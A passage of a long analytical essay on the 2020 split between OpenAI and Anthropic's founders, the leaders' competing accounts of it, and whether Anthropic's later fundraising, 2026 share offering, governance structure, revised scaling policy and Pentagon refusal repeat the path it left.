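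By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman wrote at length that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He had shown the review beforehand to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

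None of these quarrels concerned customers, prices or investors' rights, and several took place before OpenAI had anything to sell. They are the best evidence that the relationship would have been in trouble even without Microsoft. Some also had little to do with safety. The anger over missing a meeting with a former president, for example, was about recognition. However, people remember shouting in a conference room more readily than a disagreement over a licence, and reporters reconstructing a feud will collect such scenes. The Journal shows that the personal conflict was severe, but the contractual one may have been serious too.

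Dario's wounded pride alone also can't easily explain why seven people left. The others may have shared his judgment of Altman, or they may have been loyal to him and his sister. According to McDowell's transcript, Daniela told the Stanford audience that she and Dario had between them managed all five of the other co-founders at OpenAI, so those five had probably heard much about Altman from their own managers.

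### What Amodei asked for

In late 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to the Journal, Amodei said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Roose adds a third condition, that the safety team could veto new product releases. According to 龙, Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped the demands would push him into a compromise. Meanwhile, the seven founders were planning their departure in a private Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". 量子位 writes that they used it to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

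Amodei's demands are the closest thing to a test of motive, since they show what he said would have kept him at OpenAI. He asked for a way to bypass Altman, distance from Brockman and the power to stop a release. He did not ask OpenAI to cancel the Microsoft deal, withdraw the API or limit its revenue. On their face, these terms indicate that he would have worked for a company that sold AI as long as people he distrusted could not overrule him.

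There are two reasons for caution. First, Amodei was bargaining, and he may have left the Microsoft deal out of his demands because it was too late to undo. By late 2020 OpenAI had already signed the contract and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Second, a veto over releases is a commercial demand as well as a safety one, because whoever holds it can delay any product and its revenue. Altman could have conceded the other two points without changing OpenAI's business, but the veto would have given the company's most cautious team control over that business.

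The demands do not show whether Amodei wanted power for its own sake, because a person who distrusts his boss will ask for much the same things as a person who wants his boss's authority. In his favor, he already had a great deal of power at OpenAI, which gave him 50% to 60% of its computing power to build GPT-3, according to Big Technology. If he had wanted only status and resources, he was doing well where he was. He did not control when to release models, how to deploy them, personnel, or how the company presented itself. But release and deployment are where a laboratory turns research into products, so his complaint about control was partly a complaint about how OpenAI did business.

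Amodei may have wanted only independent oversight when he asked to report directly to the board, but Altman had reason to suspect more. One of the directors, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Amodei's sister Daniela, and Altman had already accused the siblings of trying to influence the board behind his back.

### How OpenAI's leaders see the break

Big Technology reports that some people at OpenAI thought Amodei's focus on safety was a way to take control of the company. Former colleagues told Roose that he had a habit of declaring a course of action morally right and ending the argument there, which exasperated everyone outside the safety team. According to 龙, OpenAI employees now privately describe the siblings as power-hungry and hypocritical because they warn about AI while speeding up the race to build it. These critics are mostly anonymous, as are many of Altman's. But the promise Altman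 extracted in 2019 not to denigrate other people's projects suggests that people were complaining about Amodei's manner well before he left.

Brockman traces the difference to 2016, before Amodei worked at OpenAI. The two were arguing with Karnofsky in the San Francisco house Karnofsky shared with the Amodei siblings. Brockman said that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei thought it was better to tell the government first about something as sensitive as the speed of progress. Brockman took this to mean that the other two did not want the public to know, and later came to see it as a core difference between the two companies. In his view, the break was about openness, and Amodei was on the wrong side. That view does not fit very well with OpenAI's conduct in 2017, when Brockman was proposing to raise money from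 governments in exchange for AGI.

Altman has been more restrained in public. In a remark quoted in Bloomberg's film, he said that he mostly trusts Anthropic as a company, despite his differences with it. Tech Brew quotes him telling The New Yorker that his "vibes" don't match much of traditional AI safety. He thus acknowledged a difference in outlook but not any dishonesty. In his defense, he gave Amodei a promotion, a language project without Brockman, and most of the computing power, and at the end he visited Amodei to ask him to stay. These actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman wanted the safety camp gone, though an executive who cared only about revenue might have done the same, because Amodei's team was building the model that OpenAI was about to sell.

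Both sides now tell the story as competitors. The Journal reports that Anthropic's internal name for its brand strategy is the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has likened OpenAI and others to tobacco companies. In early 2026, after OpenAI announced a deal for classified work with the Defense Department, he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that he had often seen such behavior from Altman. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* says OpenAI's wish to beat Anthropic has caused tension among its executives, including a clash over how quickly it could prepare to sell shares. Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its founders were honest and left a dishonest company, while OpenAI gains if the public sees Amodei as an ambitious deputy who did not get his way. The evidence from before 2021 therefore deserves more weight than either side's later statements,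 and much of it comes from Amodei's own notes.

OpenAI also disputes that its business decisions were unusual. A spokesperson told Big Technology in 2025 that its choices about partnerships, model releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

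## Did Anthropic repeat the path its founders left?

More than 1,000 people have signed a harsher version of OpenAI's remark that Anthropic now makes the same business choices. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the effort, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

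The signatories are an odd mixture. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Another, Guillaume Verdon, is better known as Beff Jezos. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) identifies him with e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop faster. The two are unlikely to agree on what a safe AI company would look like, but both believe Anthropic profits from a reputation for caution it doesn't deserve.

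Karen Hao argues that OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, mirrored Sam Altman's choices. In January 2026, The Atlantic portrayed Anthropic as a company at odds with itself.

Critics often combine two charges, hypocrisy and drift. The founders are hypocrites about commerce only if they once objected to commerce as such, and the evidence from before 2021 is mostly against that. Dario Amodei's farewell memo allowed for a company that was one quarter "market", and he has since denied that commercialization was the problem. The charge of drift would hold regardless of why the founders left, if Anthropic has moved away from its own stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

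### Were they racing already?

Some critics in the AI-safety movement think the founders were already moderate accelerationists at OpenAI, speeding up AI while giving safety as the reason. Much of the evidence comes from Hao's book. In her account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and he wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but they lost the argument. In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, four of Anthropic's seven founders, published the scaling laws, which any competitor could use to estimate what it would gain from a bigger model.

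Amodei reasoned that a careful laboratory with a lead could use it to make models safe. His critics reply that publishing the method gave the lead away. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but that Google's executives and most investors held back until OpenAI released ChatGPT, almost two years after the founders had left. The launch of ChatGPT therefore did more to start the race than Amodei's research did, although OpenAI could hardly have built ChatGPT so soon without that research.

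This criticism is in tension with the charge that Anthropic has drifted. If the founders were already racing in 2019, Anthropic has continued what they did at OpenAI.

### From a withheld chatbot to an $81 billion share sale

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after ChatGPT had become hugely popular. A company that cared only about sales would have launched first, so the delay counts in the founders' favor. It also shows how little one company's restraint could achieve, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

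Anthropic then took money from the kind of investor missing from its first $124 million. Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI had angered Amodei, joined Amazon and Google as a backer in November 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic announced another $30 billion in funding at a $380 billion valuation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

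Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (Anthropic, 2026). The offering totaled $81.3 billion, 81 times what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares, for $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest. That price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), so the buyers received a little over 5% of it.

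Sales had grown just as fast. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes these figures from the prospectus as Anthropic amended it on 2 November:

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.3 billion | $693 million loss |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 had been only $1.4 billion. Most of the net losses, $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, came from an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the business made a profit excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations.

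Anthropic's prospectus lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. But a company that has promised to spend so much has to keep selling more, whoever sits on its board. Anthropic has taken on the commercial pressure that Amodei warned colleagues about in 2019, on a much larger scale than OpenAI faced then.

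"The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He added that Anthropic makes things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. The admission is candid, though it is also flattering to Anthropic.

### The need for revenue and the race to the top

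Amodei's main defense of selling AI is that Anthropic must build frontier models, the most capable ones available, to study their dangers and influence how others handle them. These models cost billions of dollars, and customers and investors will provide that much only to a company that competes. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that if Anthropic doesn't compete, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

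The argument is reasonable, and it justifies a great deal of commerce. But OpenAI made it first, for its capped-profit company in 2019 and for the API a year later. Anyone who accepts it from Anthropic should accept it from OpenAI too, so it doesn't distinguish the two companies.

Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" is supposed to make Anthropic's path different from OpenAI's. He argues that a successful company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to copy them, because they compete for the same employees and customers. His favorite example is interpretability research, which Anthropic invested in early and other laboratories later built up their own teams to do. Safety policies followed a similar pattern. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its comparable Preparedness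 Framework three months later.

It is hard to know how much of this was imitation. Governments and researchers were asking every large laboratory for such policies in late 2023, so OpenAI might have written one without Anthropic's example. One of OpenAI's strongest safety rules today came from a regulator. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

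Companies also speed up to match one another. In a close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This largely confirms the factual part of the critics' statement, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI and competes to build it. The dispute is over whether a more careful company in the lead would reduce the danger more than its presence in the race increases it.

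### Who controls Anthropic

The founders left a company where people they distrusted could overrule them, and they have made that nearly impossible at their own.

| | OpenAI, 2019–2020 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Public benefit corporation with shares on Nasdaq |
| Limit on investors' profits | 100 times the investment, for the first round | None |
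| Dependence on one investor | Heavy: Microsoft's $1 billion, and Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider | Spread over several large backers, but with a $121.3 billion commitment to Google's cloud |
| Who elects the board | No shareholder vote; the nonprofit's board was in charge, with a seat open to Microsoft | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' share decides the other three |
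| Who can stop a release | Executives; the safety team had no veto | Executives and the board, with no explicit rule on who has the last word |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. One seat is vacant. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

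The founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. It pays no dividends, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, its votes split the same way as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the arrangement. Until then, the founders can generally outvote ordinary shareholders. Amazon and Google hold stock with no vote except where the law requires one.

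This partly addresses the worry about profit-seeking investors, because shareholders who want Anthropic to release a model sooner or spend less on safety cannot outvote the founders. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own stakes. At the offering price, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Each would therefore still keep about $4 billion in stock, which rises and falls with the share price.

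Investors can also gain power over a company by contract rather than by votes, which is how Microsoft became able to block OpenAI's mergers. Anthropic's investors had an unpublished rights agreement before the offering, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous loops (2026), who thinks it probably gave the investors' director some powers. No veto like Microsoft's has come to light at Anthropic, but if the company ever granted one to a backer, Amodei would be guilty of hypocrisy, because a veto is what he objected to in 2019.

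The Trust has attracted more criticism than the founders' share, largely because Anthropic presents it as the safeguard for its mission. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and he said this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees now elect their own successors. The trust agreement is secret, so outsiders cannot check how someone might dismantle the Trust.

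The Trust's majority has also been less secure in practice than under its formal rules. In early October 2026, loops found, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors it had chosen and three it had not, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Because the chief executive breaks ties, Dario could have won a vote against all three of the Trust's directors if the other two it had not chosen sided with him.

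Mowshowitz's more lasting objection is that, in his reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI. The power to overrule is troubling because of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Its board had full legal authority to fire Altman and did so, but employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. If a future Trust tried to restrain popular founders, the founders and staff could resist together in the same way, with a formal vote as well as the threat to resign.

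Anthropic responds that somebody has to protect its mission from the stock market. Its prospectus, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, calls the founders "distinctly equipped" to do this. After the founders leave, the Trust's power will matter more, and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. According to the same article, Anthropic is using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. At most listed companies, that committee would consist of independent directors.

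The founders are therefore well protected against investors but rather weakly supervised themselves. That makes sense if they left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, since people who trust one another see less need for a check on their own group. But outsiders now have to trust the Amodeis' good faith, as OpenAI's employees had to trust Altman's.

OpenAI arguably now comes closer than Anthropic to having the kind of release veto that Dario Amodei demanded in 2020. Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's managers must defer to the board over releasing a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI's safety committee now has written authority to stop such a release. But that authority is limited, since Altman or a deputy makes the initial decision and many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told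 Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, which should reduce this problem.

### The promise to pause

Critics are right that Anthropic weakened at least one important safety promise. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stop developing stronger models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026, it published a third version of the policy that replaced this binding commitment with nonbinding roadmaps.

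A serious argument for the change is that a laboratory that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, leaving the danger in place. Anthropic takes the same view of slowing down in general. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when competitors carry on, because that is when a company is most tempted to break it.

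Anthropic's course most resembles OpenAI's in its withdrawal of an earlier promise. Amodei had felt betrayed when Microsoft's veto undercut OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI left the clause out of its principles in April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop. Both companies made these promises when the time to keep them seemed far off, and withdrew them as it approached. The race to the top ought to discourage such withdrawals, but it can also encourage them, because a rival has less reason to keep a burdensome promise once the company with the best reputation for safety has abandoned its own.

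In its amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the revised policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that extra safety rules would then apply. Anthropic's business plan depends on this same acceleration, so the company will have a strong financial reason to interpret those rules leniently.

### Refusing the Pentagon

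The best evidence against drift is that, in the same month as the weaker policy, Anthropic refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

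Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the litigation that followed. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

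Anthropic refused the government's terms, which a company that put revenue above everything else would have accepted. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work. Anthropic's refusal also fits the human-rights conditions that Amodei failed to get OpenAI to adopt in 2018, and eight years later he could enforce a rule of that kind himself.

Still, Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, during the dispute. The refusal also concerned what customers may do with Claude, whereas the critics mainly object to how fast Anthropic builds the next model. Slowing down would threaten its whole business, and Anthropic has said it will not slow down alone.
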